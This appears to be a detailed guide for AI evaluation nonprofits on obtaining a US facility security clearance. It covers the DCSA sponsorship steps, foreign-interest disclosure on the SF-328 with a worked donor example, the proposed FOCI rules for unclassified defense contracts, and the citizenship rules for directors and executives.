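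- The senior management official has ultimate authority over the organization's operations. In most nonprofits this is the chief executive.
- The facility security officer supervises the day-to-day protection of classified information.
- The insider threat program senior official runs the program for spotting employees who might misuse their access.

The two security officials must be employees and US citizens, so an outside consultant cannot fill either post. Jones notes that one employee can hold more than one of the three posts, which helps small organizations. The government can also require clearances for other key management personnel, such as directors, or allow the board to formally exclude them from classified access. The example evaluator's chief executive is Dutch, which is a problem because only US citizens can ordinarily hold a personnel clearance.

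Citizens who apply for a personnel clearance are likely to get one. The director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals told NISPPAC (2026), the program's advisory committee of officials and industry representatives, that 98% of personnel clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably. If a cleared nonprofit appoints a new chief executive, its board can exclude that person from classified access while the investigation runs, but a cleared employee must cover the security duties until it ends. The two security officials cannot be excluded this way, so it is sensible to have a cleared deputy for each.

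An organization fails the sixth condition if, in the government's judgment, it is under so much FOCI that a clearance would be inconsistent with the national interest. The example evaluator's $3 million in foreign income and its foreign director do not automatically disqualify it, and an organization that does fail may be able to pass after mitigation.

The seventh requires enough cleared employees to carry out the NISPOM rule's requirements. The eighth requires that the organization not pose an unacceptable risk to national security, which lets the government weigh facts the other requirements don't cover. For example, an official might consider a security lapse such as the theft of METR's access key in March 2026, even though such a lapse is not unlawful conduct by the victim.

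The ninth condition adds any further requirements for the type of information involved. Restricted Data and sensitive compartmented information (the category for intelligence sources and methods) both have such requirements, so an evaluator cleared at Top Secret could still be refused access to either.

### From sponsorship package to determination

For an evaluator that DCSA handles, the steps run as follows:

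1. The agency defines the classified work, usually in a DD Form 254. The document gives the level of classification, the places where the evaluator will see or store material, and any special categories.
2. The sponsor files a request in DCSA's online system, naming the evaluator, its proposed facility security officer and a government contact. If the evaluator needs access before the award, the sponsor adds the agency's written approval.
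3. DCSA accepts the request, rejects it or asks for more information. After a rejection the sponsor must file a new request.
4. The evaluator uploads its governing documents and forms. These include the SF-328 on foreign ties, a list of key management personnel and a security agreement, DD Form 441, that commits it to following the NISPOM rule.
5. DCSA reviews the package, decides which leaders need clearances and holds an orientation meeting. The evaluator submits those leaders' background questionnaires and fingerprints.
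6. DCSA settles any mitigation and, once the required leaders are cleared, issues the facility clearance.

An undated Department of Defense chart puts the document upload between days 10 and 20 and the initial review between days 20 and 45. Jones reports that days 20 and 45 are deadlines for the applicant, not for DCSA's decision, and that they are counted in calendar days from the email DCSA sends when it accepts the sponsorship.

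DCSA receives about 1,500 to 1,700 application packages a year and returns 67% of them because something is missing or incomplete, according to a December 2025 DCSA newsletter cited by Jones. The named causes are ownership charts, SF-328 answers, and lists of key management personnel that contradict the organization's governing documents. A charity has no shareholders to chart, but its list of key management personnel can easily contradict its bylaws, for instance by leaving out powers that the bylaws give a founder or member organization.

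DCSA's *Updated Sponsorship and Facility Clearance Package Submission Procedures* (2023) set out new procedures, effective March 1, 2023, meant to reduce this back-and-forth. According to Jones, a sponsorship request resubmitted with the same defects now loses its place in the queue. In March 2026, DCSA told NISPPAC that a new handbook for applicants was in draft. Until it appears, newcomers have DCSA's *Facility Clearance (FCL) Orientation Handbook* (2021), parts of which are out of date. For example, Jones found that its later deadline for fingerprints no longer applies.

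### How long it takes and what it costs

DCSA publishes no expected processing time, and Jones quotes the agency as saying it "is unable to provide a timeline due to many variables." The Defense Department's chart gives averages only for personnel clearances (80 days for Top Secret and 56 for Secret) and lists about a year for mitigation for organizations under FOCI. The chart is undated, so these figures are a rough guide. More recent evidence suggests delays in personnel clearances too. In March 2026, DCSA had a backlog of 3,000 cases awaiting a decision at the investigation level used for Top Secret and 9,000 at the level used for Secret.

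DCSA (2026) set much faster targets in a June plan for the next two fiscal years. It aims to complete its vetting for facility clearances and FOCI within 14 days of receiving a package in 90% of cases, and within 30 days in the rest. The target for mitigation is 45 days on average. Meeting these targets depends partly on a new computer system, and 14 days looks too short for a full background investigation of a leader who has never held a clearance, so the example evaluator should not build a project schedule around them.

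An interim clearance can shorten the wait, but DCSA grants one at its discretion. According to Jones, the 2021 handbook makes it available only to organizations with no unmitigated FOCI, so a nonprofit with significant foreign ties would probably have to mitigate those first. The government-wide regulation allows an agency to make an award before the clearance comes through, so the evaluator could start on the unclassified parts, such as building the test software, and leave the classified questions until later.

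The government charges no fee to process facility or personnel clearances. Jones quotes DCSA as telling applicants that their only cost is complying with the program's rules, but DCSA gives no figure for that cost. A nonprofit's main expenses would likely be salaries, especially the security officer's, and legal advice on the SF-328 and any mitigation.

### Being cleared for access and being cleared to store

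An organization needs separate approval to keep classified material on site, which depends on a finding that it can safeguard the material there. DCSA calls a cleared organization without that approval "non-possessing." The sponsor has to state in its request which arrangement the work requires.

An AI evaluator can avoid two slow approvals by working inside an agency's existing environment. If it ran a classified benchmark in its own office, the questions and probably the model's answers would be classified, so the computers running the model would need approval for classified use. DCSA reported in March 2026 that authorizing a classified computer system took 64 days on average. Approving the physical space takes longer, and an industry representative told NISPPAC that it was taking 12 to 18 months.

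A pilot set up by Section 874 of the 2025 defense authorization act may soon offer an option between the two. Under the pilot, small contractors and universities can do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems without building their own cleared facilities. A small evaluator that did defense work might find this attractive. However, large models need more computing power than an ordinary office system provides, and the minutes of the March meeting do not describe the pilot's capacity.

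### DCSA's capacity to oversee what it clears

An evaluator that obtains a clearance joins a large program with few inspectors. GAO counted 12,519 cleared contractor facilities under DCSA in fiscal year 2023. Defense Department policy required security reviews at 9,611 of them that year, and DCSA completed 3,618, or less than 40%. It completed 4,634 in fiscal year 2025, when it spent $163.2 million on industrial security and had 479 staff for the work.

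The shortage affects security. DCSA officials told GAO that for each year a review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities. In 2023 the agency asked the Pentagon's intelligence and security office for more staff and proposed three levels of investment. By September 2025 the office had adopted none of them, citing a lack of data and policy requirements to support the request.

About 5,000 facilities, or 40% of the program, hold no classified material or classified computer systems on site and have no FOCI. A single national center oversees them, mostly remotely. It had 11 civilian employees and 47 contractors in June 2025, and DCSA's regional staff criticized it in all 12 focus groups that GAO held. A non-possessing evaluator without foreign ties would probably come under this center. A non-possessing evaluator with FOCI mitigation in place would be due for a review every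 12 months, instead of the usual 18 for non-possessing facilities.

The software adds delays for organizations whose leaders or donors change often. Industry representatives told GAO that an update to facility information, such as a change of ownership, can take a year to be approved, and that a facility can submit only one change at a time. A nonprofit that replaced two directors and took on a foreign donor in the same year could wait a long time for DCSA to update its records.

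DCSA began developing a replacement in April 2024 and plans to spend about $163 million on it. One module assesses FOCI in defense contracts, including unclassified ones, another handles the forms that specify classified work, and the last takes over facility clearances. GAO reported that this last module was due in fiscal year 2028, but in its June plan DCSA moved the deadline for the whole system up to September 2027, the end of fiscal year 2027. GAO also found that DCSA had written the system's requirements without first asking its users, and warned that it could repeat the old system's problems. An evaluator that applies now should expect to use the old system and may have to switch partway through.

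### The Department of Energy's route

An evaluation that involves nuclear weapons data may go through the Department of Energy instead. DCSA does not serve the department, which makes its own eligibility determinations for its contractors and uses its own security orders and contract clause. The government-wide regulation does not affect the department's powers under the Atomic Energy Act.

An organization cannot apply for its own clearance from the Energy Department either. The department can both need the evaluator's work and decide whether the evaluator is eligible. The contractors that run the national laboratories are also cleared, so a laboratory that wanted help testing a model's nuclear knowledge could sponsor the example evaluator as a subcontractor.

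A clearance from DCSA saves some of this work because agencies in the program are not supposed to repeat each other's final determinations. The Energy Department must still check that the organization meets the extra requirements for Restricted Data, and staff need the department's Q or L authorization. A Q requires a Tier 5 background investigation, which is more thorough than the Tier 3 investigation required for an L.

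The department also issues access permits for Restricted Data under a separate regulation, Part 725 of Title 10. These permits are meant for organizations with a civilian use for nuclear data, such as reactor companies, so an evaluator that needs weapon design information should not count on getting one.

### Nonprofits and universities that hold clearances

The nonprofits best known for classified work have a standing relationship with an agency. RAND runs federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) for the Air Force, the Army and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. MITRE runs a systems engineering center for the Defense Department, and MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory for the same department. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory has worked for the Navy since the Second World War.

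Universities have also had to fit large governing boards into rules written with companies in mind. The regents of the University of California and of the University of Texas System have passed resolutions that bar board members from classified access and leave a small group of cleared officials in charge of classified work. At NISPPAC's March 2026 meeting, an industry representative urged DCSA to stop putting universities through a process that mirrors the one for companies.

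Some universities would rather not hold the clearance themselves. AUECO's *How to become a cleared facility* (2022), a presentation from an association of university export control officers, describes several alternatives. The sponsor can host the work at its own site, though the university would still need a non-possessing clearance. The sponsor can also clear individual researchers through joint appointments. Or the university can place the clearance in a separate company, foundation, charity or other legal entity, if that entity is sufficiently independent legally and financially. An AI evaluator could likewise keep its classified work in an affiliated charity with its own board, but the affiliate would need its own sponsor and would have to meet the same nine conditions.

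These cases show that charities and universities can be cleared, but finding a sponsor is likely to be harder for an evaluator funded by donors. Agencies commission classified research from RAND and the university laboratories year after year, whereas a donor-funded evaluator first has to persuade an agency to seek its help.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether an AI safety nonprofit holds or is seeking a facility clearance. The NISPOM rule forbids cleared organizations to use their status for advertising or promotion, so the lack of any mention on a nonprofit's website is weak evidence that it has no clearance. The rule does let cleared organizations advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance, so signs of a facility clearance are more likely to appear on a nonprofit's recruitment page.

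## Declaring foreign donors, grants and contracts

A sponsored evaluator declares its foreign ties on Standard Form 328 (SF-328), answering nine questions "yes" or "no" and supplying documents to support each "yes." Questions 3 and 8 are about directors and managers. The other seven cover money, agreements and power over the organization, and any charity with a foreign donor will answer "yes" to at least one of them.

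A "yes" answer leads to a review but does not disqualify the applicant. Jones explains in *FOCI and the SF-328* that DCSA then weighs eight factors, including espionage against US targets, the sensitivity of the information at stake and whether a foreign government controls the organization. If DCSA finds FOCI, the applicant may still become eligible through mitigation.

Wrongly answering "no" about a foreign tie can do more harm than answering "yes." A misleading or partial answer can be grounds for refusing or revoking a clearance, and a knowingly false one is a federal crime. When in doubt, it is usually safer to answer "yes" and explain why the tie gives the foreign party no power over the organization.

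The question wording used here comes from the May 2025 version of the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025). The General Services Administration's forms library lists a newer revision, dated February 2026 (*Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests*, 2026). Jones describes that revision as having nine questions and the same percentage thresholds. An applicant should file the newer version and check any answers drafted for the older one against the new instructions.

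### Who counts as a foreign person

Most of the questions concern a "foreign person," a term from the regulations on foreign investment in US companies. It covers foreign citizens (including US permanent residents), foreign governments and foreign entities, and any entity that one of them controls or could control. A charity registered in Delaware is therefore a foreign person if a Norwegian citizen has the power to run it.

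The applicant's answers must also cover its parents, subsidiaries, branches and divisions. This could be awkward for an evaluation project inside a larger charity. If the project has to be cleared through that charity, the form would cover the charity's other foreign donors and contracts, including those of projects unrelated to AI.

### Ownership, debts and anything else

Question 1 covers foreign persons who own 5 percent or more of the organization. A charity without shares or similar ownership interests can normally answer "no." Question 2 covers stakes of 10 percent or more that the organization holds in foreign entities. An American evaluator that owned a British subsidiary would answer "yes" and have to describe any research, software development or administrative work the subsidiary did for it.

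Question 6 covers debts, liabilities and obligations to foreign persons. It has no minimum amount and includes money owed to a foreign-owned US business, so an applicant with a credit line from a Canadian bank's US subsidiary must answer "yes." A promise to return unspent grant money to a foreign foundation may also be an obligation, so it would be sensible to list it. An applicant that answers "yes" must report its total assets and liabilities for the last three fiscal years and explain any loan terms that let an outsider take over its operations.

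Question 9 is a catch-all that requires a "yes" if anything else indicates that a foreign person could influence the organization in a way that exposes government information or harms government work. For example, an American evaluator might have to answer "yes" if it shares a computer network with a sister charity in London whose administrators could open its files, even if the charity gives it no money and appoints none of its directors.

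### Power to appoint or direct

Question 4 matters most for a charity because it comes closest to the legal definition of FOCI. The answer is "yes" if a foreign person has direct or indirect power to control the choice or tenure of board members or managers, or to control or direct "any decisions or activities" of the organization. As in that definition, the power counts even if the foreign person doesn't use it.

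A charity's bylaws and grant agreements are the most likely places to find this power. Bylaws might let a foreign founding organization elect two trustees. A grant agreement might require the donor's consent before the evaluator replaces its research director, or give the donor a deciding vote on a committee that chooses which models to test. The evaluator should also read old agreements, because a consent right from its first year may still be in force.

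The phrase "any decisions or activities" is broader than the regulatory definition of FOCI, which covers only power that could expose classified information or harm classified work. If a foreign foundation could veto the evaluator's public events program, the evaluator would probably have to answer "yes" to question 4 without being under FOCI. In its explanation, the evaluator can argue that it is not under FOCI by showing that its events staff have no part in testing and that the donor has no say over anything else.

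The instructions call for governing documents with any answer to question 4, even a "no". They also call for a description of each foreign person's authority, including whether that person can act alone. The example evaluator's answer is "yes" regardless of its donors' terms, because its Dutch chief executive has the power to direct its activities.

Restricted grants are the most common difficulty. Suppose the Swiss foundation that gives the example evaluator $0.8 million requires it to spend the money on tests of biological risk. The foundation has influenced what the evaluator works on, but this looks like an ordinary grant to declare under question 5, because the evaluator accepted the purpose once and then runs the project itself. The case for answering "yes" to question 4 is much stronger if the foundation must approve each test, can choose the project's leader, or can stop publication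 of results it dislikes.

It is less clear whether a donor's ability not to renew a grant counts as power to direct the organization. Every donor has that ability, so counting it would make the answer to question 4 "yes" for every charity with foreign money. But an evaluator that got half its income from one foreign foundation might well change its plans if the program officer privately asked it to. The form defines influence to include open and covert efforts that affect an organization's decisions. An evaluator that has received such a request should disclose it under question 4 or question 9, even if it refused.

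### Grants and agreements of any size

Question 5 covers any contract, agreement, understanding, grant, side letter or arrangement with a foreign person. There is no minimum value, and an understanding can be oral or implied. *DCSA Releases Updated Standard Form 328, Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) notes that grants and side letters were added to the earlier text. The addition removes any doubt that a charity must declare a foreign donation that comes with a grant letter.

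The instructions extend the question well beyond donors, to suppliers, academic partnerships, technology-sharing agreements, staff exchanges and visa sponsorships. An evaluator with no foreign income might answer "yes" because it sponsors a researcher's work visa or uses a bookkeeping firm in Toronto. The license for a Chinese company's downloadable model is arguably an agreement with a foreign person too. An evaluator that used such a model as a tool in work for a US agency would have to identify the supplier and the affected product.

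For each tie, the applicant gives the foreign person's name, country and address, the nature and length of the relationship, and the share of gross income it provides. The applicant must also describe any technology or services involved and state whether they relate to defense or nuclear matters, controlled unclassified or classified information, or export-controlled technology. Payment in kind counts, so the applicant would also need to report free access to an unreleased model from a French developer.

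Nonprofits have three further items to supply:

- A breakdown of foreign participants or members by country, with numbers and percentages.
- Details of any foreign person who has special rights or representation.
- A description of the levels of membership, if there are any, and the rights attached to each.

Most evaluators have staff and donors but no members, so they can answer these questions briefly. An association whose members include foreign research groups would need to give longer answers. A university would answer a different set of questions, including how many foreign graduate students, research students and faculty are in the school or program that does the government work.

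The applicant must make "all reasonable efforts" to know its business relationships and must train the staff who negotiate agreements to report foreign ones, but it does not have to question every supplier and donor about nationality. An applicant with many small foreign ties may summarize them by country if they are unrelated to defense or nuclear work and represent less than 5 percent of gross income. The summary cannot include suppliers used in government work, or foreigners who provide services such as computing, recruitment or legal advice.

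The official estimate for completing the whole form is 100 minutes, averaged over all filers. Jones advises treating this as a minimum. A charity that keeps its grant letters in several people's inboxes will need far longer for question 5 alone.

### The revenue thresholds

Question 7 has two parts, both about the last fiscal year. The answer to part (a) is "yes" if any single foreign person provided 5 percent or more of the organization's revenue, net income, tuition, gifts or endowments. The answer to part (b) is "yes" if all foreign persons together provided 15 percent or more. Before May 2025 the combined threshold was 30 percent, according to Friedman and colleagues, and the question did not mention tuition, gifts or endowments.

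The example evaluator received $3 million of its $20 million from three foreign sources. The right-hand column shows what would happen if it had raised another $5 million in the United States that year.

| Source | Amount | Share of $20 million | Share of $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian donor | $1.2 million | 6% | 4.8% |
| Canadian government body | $1.0 million | 5% | 4.0% |
| Swiss foundation | $0.8 million | 4% | 3.2% |
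| All foreign sources | $3.0 million | 15% | 12% |

On revenue of $20 million, the answer to both parts is "yes." The Norwegian and Canadian sources each account for at least 5 percent, and the total is exactly 15 percent, which meets the threshold of "15 percent or more." Under the old form, the answer to part (b) would have been "no." With the extra $5 million, both answers become "no."

Even with the extra money, the evaluator still answers "yes" to question 5, so DCSA still learns about all three sources. The instructions for question 7 also call for the percentages and the foreign sources' names, whether the answer is yes or no. The extra money does strengthen the evaluator's argument that its foreign funders have little leverage, since it could lose all its foreign income and still have $22 million. But it doesn't help if the Norwegian donor can choose a trustee, because that power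 does not depend on the size of the gift.

Foreign donations to an independent charity fall under question 7, because the question covers revenue from any foreign person and a US charity records donations as revenue. This holds even though the form defines a "gift" as a voluntary transfer to an academic institution, and most evaluators are not academic institutions.

The definition does affect what the donation is compared with. A university may have to calculate a foreign donor's share of all gifts as well as of total revenue, while an independent charity can reasonably use total revenue alone. Suppose $12 million of the example evaluator's $20 million came from donations and the rest from contracts. The Norwegian's $1.2 million would be 6 percent of revenue but 10 percent of donations. If the extra $5 million came from a US contract, the share of revenue would fall to 4.8 percent and the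 share of donations would stay at 10 percent. An evaluator whose "no" depends on using total revenue alone should give both figures in the remarks.

Net income also suits charities poorly because it is roughly the year's surplus, which may be close to zero or negative, and donations are hard to trace to it. The form has no instructions for this, so total revenue is the more useful measure, and the charity can note its surplus alongside it.

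Multi-year grants can distort a donor's share of revenue. Under US accounting rules, a charity generally records an unconditional multi-year pledge as revenue in the year the donor makes it. If the Norwegian donor pledged $3.6 million over three years, the example evaluator might record all of it in the first year, raising that year's revenue to $22.4 million and the donor's share to about 16 percent. The donor's recorded share could then be zero in the next two years, even though a payment arrived in each. The evaluator should explain how it records pledges and also list the payments, or its answers will seem to change from year to year for no reason.

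### Who pays for AI evaluation

The large philanthropic funders in this field are mostly American, though some of their money comes from foreign sources. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is based in San Francisco and gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who are both American. Its grantees have included SecureBio and Apollo Research. The American nonprofit TED runs the Audacious Project, which pools money from many donors and backed METR with about $17 million in 2024. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt founded Schmidt Sciences, another American funder of AI safety research.

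Other funders would need more explanation on an SF-328. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes grants mainly for Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer. The Future of Life Institute is an American charity, but in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the Russian-born Canadian who co-created Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars. The institute describes the gift as unconditional. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors on AI safety and other causes, is based in London. Effektiv Spenden, one of METR's named supporters, is German.

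The foreign ties described here are to allied countries, except for Buterin's birth in Russia, which the United States lists as a foreign adversary. Ties to allies should be easier to explain, because DCSA considers where the influence comes from. But citizens of allied countries are still foreign persons, so an evaluator cannot leave donors off the form just because they are Estonian or Canadian.

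### Donors that are hard to classify

**Foreign donors who give through a US fund.** Many wealthy people give through donor-advised funds. The donor gives money to a US charity, which then owns it and makes grants on the donor's advice. If the example evaluator's Norwegian donor gave the $1.2 million through such a fund, the money would come from a US source on paper. The foreign share of revenue would drop to 9 percent, and the answer to question 7(b) would change to "no." The answer to 7(a) would stay "yes" only because of the Canadian grant.

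An evaluator that knew who supplied the money would be unwise to rely on that result. Question 4 covers indirect power, and question 9 covers foreign influence that the other answers don't capture. If the Norwegian donor negotiated the grant and receives the progress reports, DCSA would want to know, and leaving the donor out could look like concealment. The evaluator can name the US fund as the legal source, then name the Norwegian donor and describe the donor's rights.

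A US foundation with foreign trustees is a foreign person only if foreigners control it or could control it. One Swiss citizen on a board of seven would not normally have that power. A foundation whose Swiss founder can dismiss the other six trustees probably is a foreign person, so its grants would count toward both parts of question 7. A foundation can be fully American even if a Canadian endowed it, provided the Canadian kept no control.

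**Platforms that pool donations.** A German platform that passes on money from 4,000 small donors is itself a German entity, so its grant looks like income from one foreign person and could reach 5 percent even if no donor gave more than $500. The evaluator should report it that way and add that the donors are numerous and unconnected, which makes it less likely that any one of them has leverage.

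**Anonymous gifts.** If the evaluator knows who a foreign donor is, it must name the donor on the form, even if the donor is anonymous to the public. The completed form is controlled unclassified information, and the government has agreed to invoke the available exemptions from public-records law for forms that an applicant submits in confidence and marks as confidential. The evaluator can tell the donor this, but it should not promise to keep the donor's name from the government.

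If the charity itself does not know who the donor is, it cannot answer accurately. A $1 million gift from an unknown source would be 5 percent of the example evaluator's revenue and could determine the answer to part (a) by itself. An evaluator that may want a clearance should refuse money above a set limit, perhaps 1 percent of revenue, unless someone it trusts can confirm the donor's identity and nationality.

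The form has no special rule for cryptocurrency. Anyone can send coins to a published address, and the sender may be impossible to identify. Prices also move quickly, so the same gift might be 4 percent of revenue when it arrives and 6 percent when the evaluator sells it. The evaluator should use the value in its audited accounts and keep the record of the sale. Using a processor that checks donors' identities before accepting coins would avoid most of these problems.

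**Work for foreign governments.** An evaluator with ties like METR's to the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office would answer "yes" to question 5 even if the work was unpaid, and would include any payments in its totals for question 7. The contract terms matter more than the amount. A government client has little power over the evaluator if it only buys a finished report, but considerably more if it can direct the evaluator's staff or claim rights over tools that the evaluator also uses for a US agency.

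Reviewers might worry most about information passing from one client to another. If the example evaluator tested models for its Canadian client while helping to write a classified US benchmark, the same researcher might learn a secret method in one project and be tempted to reuse it in the other. Separate staff and computers would partly address that concern, and the evaluator should be ready to describe this arrangement when it files the form.

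### Official questions about foreign influence on AI policy

In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the attorney general about foreign influence on US AI policy. He asked whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. That law requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government, organization or individual to disclose it.

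The letter was a request for information, not a finding that the group had broken the law. It concerned a foreign group's own political activity, whereas an SF-328 review concerns the power foreign interests have over an American organization. An evaluator can take a large foreign grant without becoming a foreign agent if it does no political work at the donor's direction or request. It can also be under FOCI without doing any political work.

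The two questions could still overlap in practice. An evaluator that publishes policy recommendations and has foreign donors should expect someone to ask whether the donors shaped the recommendations. Grant letters that give the donor no say over research or publications would help it answer, whether the question comes from a senator or DCSA.

### When the form applies without a clearance

Section 847 extends FOCI review to unclassified defense contracts. It requires Defense Department contractors and subcontractors with contracts above $5 million to disclose their beneficial owners and whether they are under FOCI. A charity usually has no beneficial owner to name, but it would still have to answer the questions about foreign power, grants and revenue.

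Sources disagree about whether this duty already binds contractors. Jones treats the requirement as current, as does the law firm Goodwin's guide to the 2025 form. The statute is in force, but the contract clause that would apply it was still a proposal in mid-2026. McGuireWoods' *DoW Proposed Rule Would Impose New FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026) reports that, as of May, DCSA was addressing FOCI only for contractors that needed classified access. An evaluator can check whether the duty applies to its own contract by looking for the clause in the solicitation.

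Under the proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on May 7, a bidder would file an SF-328 in DCSA's online system, and the contracting officer could not award a contract above $5 million unless the system showed the bidder as eligible. If the office buying the work found a risk that could be mitigated, the bidder would have to accept the mitigation measures at the time of award and carry them out within 90 days. King & Spalding's *The FOCI Requirements Are Coming to Unclassified Defense Contracts* describes that acceptance as a condition of award.

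Ninety days is a short time for a charity, because its board may meet only four times a year, and changing the bylaws or a foreign grant agreement might require consent from people who have no reason to hurry. An evaluator planning to bid should therefore check these documents for troublesome terms before the solicitation appears.

The duties would continue during the contract, and a contractor would update its form whenever its foreign ties changed. If it decided that a change might put it under FOCI, it would have three business days to report the details. If DCSA warned that the change posed a risk, the contractor would have ten business days to start a plan for dealing with it. An evaluator that accepted a large foreign grant halfway through a defense contract could face both deadlines while it was still negotiating the grant letter.

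The proposal defines a covered "company" as a corporation, limited liability company, limited partnership, business trust, business association or similar entity. It has no exemption for nonprofits, and most US charities are corporations, so it would cover them. Its test for FOCI is also wider than the one for classified work. It includes cases where foreign power over a contractor might compromise sensitive data or systems, or harm the contractor's ability to do the job.

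Many evaluators would still fall outside the rule because their contracts are too small. The threshold is "in excess of $5 million," so a single Pentagon contract for exactly $5 million, the extra amount in the revenue example, would not be covered. The proposal also exempts commercial products and services. An evaluator that sells the same model tests to private developers might qualify for this exemption, unless a senior official decided that the contract posed a risk because of sensitive data, systems or processes. A contract to probe unreleased models for the military would be an obvious candidate for that decision. The department had not yet designated the official when it published the proposal.

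The rules for research grants are less settled. According to DCSA's *National Defense Authorization Act, Section 847*, the Department of Defense's internal policy covers any "defense research assistance award" above $5 million as well as contracts. Goodwin (2024) notes that these awards include grants and cooperative agreements, the forms of funding a nonprofit is most likely to receive. However, the proposed rule amends only the department's procurement regulations, which do not govern grants. The internal policy, *DoDI 5205.87* (2024), separately requires threat assessments for mission-critical purchases, including research assistance agreements. A nonprofit applying for a large defense grant should ask the grants officer whether it must file an SF-328.

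Under section 847, DCSA reports the risk to the part of the Defense Department that wants the work, which then decides whether to award the contract. DCSA does not grant the evaluator a clearance in this process.

The public comment period closed on July 6, after 36 comments. In *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026), Covington expected a final rule later in the year and advised contractors to register in DCSA's system and prepare a current SF-328 in advance. The department estimated that the rule could affect 37,740 organizations, about three times the number of cleared facilities that DCSA oversees. DCSA says it has the resources for the added reviews, but it has fallen far behind on inspections, so an evaluator waiting for an ordinary facility clearance has reason to worry about delays.

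The form has a few smaller uses outside the clearance program. Goodwin lists the Defense Department's research funding for small businesses, the vetting of firms that certify contractors' cybersecurity, and an Enhanced Security Program through which companies without a facility clearance can see certain classified information. A nonprofit cannot win one of the small-business awards, but it can be the research partner of a company that does. The company may then have to declare the partnership if the nonprofit is under foreign control.

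## Foreign-born directors, executives and staff

The clearance rules for people depend on citizenship, not birthplace. A director born abroad who has become a US citizen can hold any post in a cleared evaluator. A foreign citizen ordinarily cannot hold the top post, even after living in the United States for 30 years. Being born abroad is different from being a foreign citizen, a dual citizen (a citizen of both the United States and another country), or a US permanent resident (a foreign citizen with a "green card", who can live and work in the country indefinitely).

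| Person | Foreign person on the SF-328? | Able to hold a personnel clearance? |
|---|---|---|
| Born abroad, now only a US citizen | No | Yes |
| Citizen of the United States and another country | No | Yes, after a review of any foreign ties |
| Foreign citizen with US permanent residence | Yes | No |
| Foreign citizen on a temporary visa | Yes | No |

The right-hand column follows from Executive Order 12968, which limits eligibility for classified access to US citizens, as ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* notes. The middle column depends on a series of linked definitions.

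### Why a permanent resident is a foreign person

On the SF-328, "foreign person" includes any foreign national, under section 800.224 of the Treasury's foreign investment rules (reproduced by FindLaw). Those rules define a foreign national as any individual other than a US national, and the companion real estate rules use the same wording (CustomsMobile, *§ 802.220*). A US national is a citizen or someone who "owes permanent allegiance to the United States" (CustomsMobile, *§ 800.253*).

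"Permanent allegiance" has a narrow legal meaning, which a permanent resident does not meet simply by feeling allegiance to the United States. eCFR's definitions give people born in American Samoa or Swains Island as examples of non-citizen nationals. The Board of Immigration Appeals held in 2003 that a person can become a US national only by birth or naturalization. The Department of Defense form also supports this reading, because applicants must give the immigration status of each foreign leader and the form lists permanent residence as an example. The example evaluator's Dutch chief executive is therefore a foreign person.

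An evaluator could answer the SF-328 questions about leaders incorrectly if it reuses a list of foreign staff from its export-control work. That list may omit permanent residents, because neither the deemed export rule nor the arms-export definition in eCFR's *§ 120.63 Foreign person* counts them as foreign. The NISPOM rule also defines "U.S. person" to include permanent residents, but the SF-328 questions about leaders do not use that term.

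### Leaders who need a clearance

Key management personnel are the officials who can influence or decide how the organization is managed or how it performs classified work, along with anyone who owns a majority stake. The Department of Energy's *Key Management Personnel* gives the same definition, so an evaluator that works on nuclear tests would list the same people.

The senior management official and the two security officials (for facility security and insider threats) must hold clearances at the organization's level and be US citizens, apart from rare exceptions. The senior management official needs access to classified information because eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* requires this official to stay fully informed about classified operations and make decisions based on classified threat reports. The senior management official must also appoint the two security officials in writing.

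The senior management official cannot delegate accountability for the facility to a subordinate. A foreign chief executive therefore can't keep final authority and leave classified matters to a cleared deputy, even if staff see classified material only at a government site.

The board chair usually needs a clearance too. In a briefing for small businesses, DCSA (2024) listed the people in a corporation who need one, including the chair or, if the board has no chair, a majority of the directors. The briefing describes corporations with shareholders, but most US charities are also corporations run by a board, so a charity should expect the same treatment unless DCSA tells it otherwise.

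Only four of the five directors on the example evaluator's board are citizens. If the board had no chair, three directors would need clearances. Appointing one of the four citizens as chair would be simpler, because only that director would then need a clearance. If the foreign director is the chair now, the board has to choose someone else.

*Frequently Asked Questions Regarding FOCI*, a page from around 2010 by DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, said that non-citizens could not be key management personnel. Under the current rule, however, a foreign director can be listed as key management personnel as long as DCSA accepts that director's exclusion from classified access.

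### How an exclusion works

When DCSA allows a leader to go without a clearance, the board passes an exclusion resolution, records it and sends DCSA a copy.

The board affirms, in wording the regulation prescribes, that the leader will not need or have classified information and that the organization can effectively keep it from them. It also affirms that the leader "does not occupy a position" that would let them harm the organization's policies or practices on classified contracts. This last part is the hardest to satisfy, because a director who cannot see classified papers could still cut the security officer's budget.

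A director with one vote in five will rarely have that kind of power. The affirmation would be doubtful if the director chaired the finance committee or if the bylaws required that director's consent to new contracts. The board should change such arrangements before it passes the resolution.

After the exclusion, the example evaluator's foreign director could not read classified reports, receive classified briefings or stay in the room while cleared directors discussed classified work. To keep the affirmation true, the director should also stay out of decisions that affect that work, such as how much to spend on protecting it. The director could still raise money, review unclassified research and vote on the evaluator's other business.

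An excluded director remains on the list of key management personnel. Each year the senior management official must certify that everyone else on the list has heard the results of the organization's security self-inspection. An excluded director would presumably receive an unclassified version of those results.

The board can also exclude someone only from information above their clearance level. A director with a Secret clearance could then serve on the board of an evaluator cleared for Top Secret. Jones notes that exclusion can allow a foreign executive to stay in their job. This could work for a head of fundraising or communications, but it does not work for a chief executive with final authority over operations, because that position affects classified contracts.

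A cleared organization can use a temporary exclusion for a new chief executive because the exclusion's prescribed wording in the eCFR omits the affirmation about the leader's position. But this does not solve the problem either, because the exclusion lasts only while the government decides on the person's clearance, and a foreign citizen is not eligible for one.

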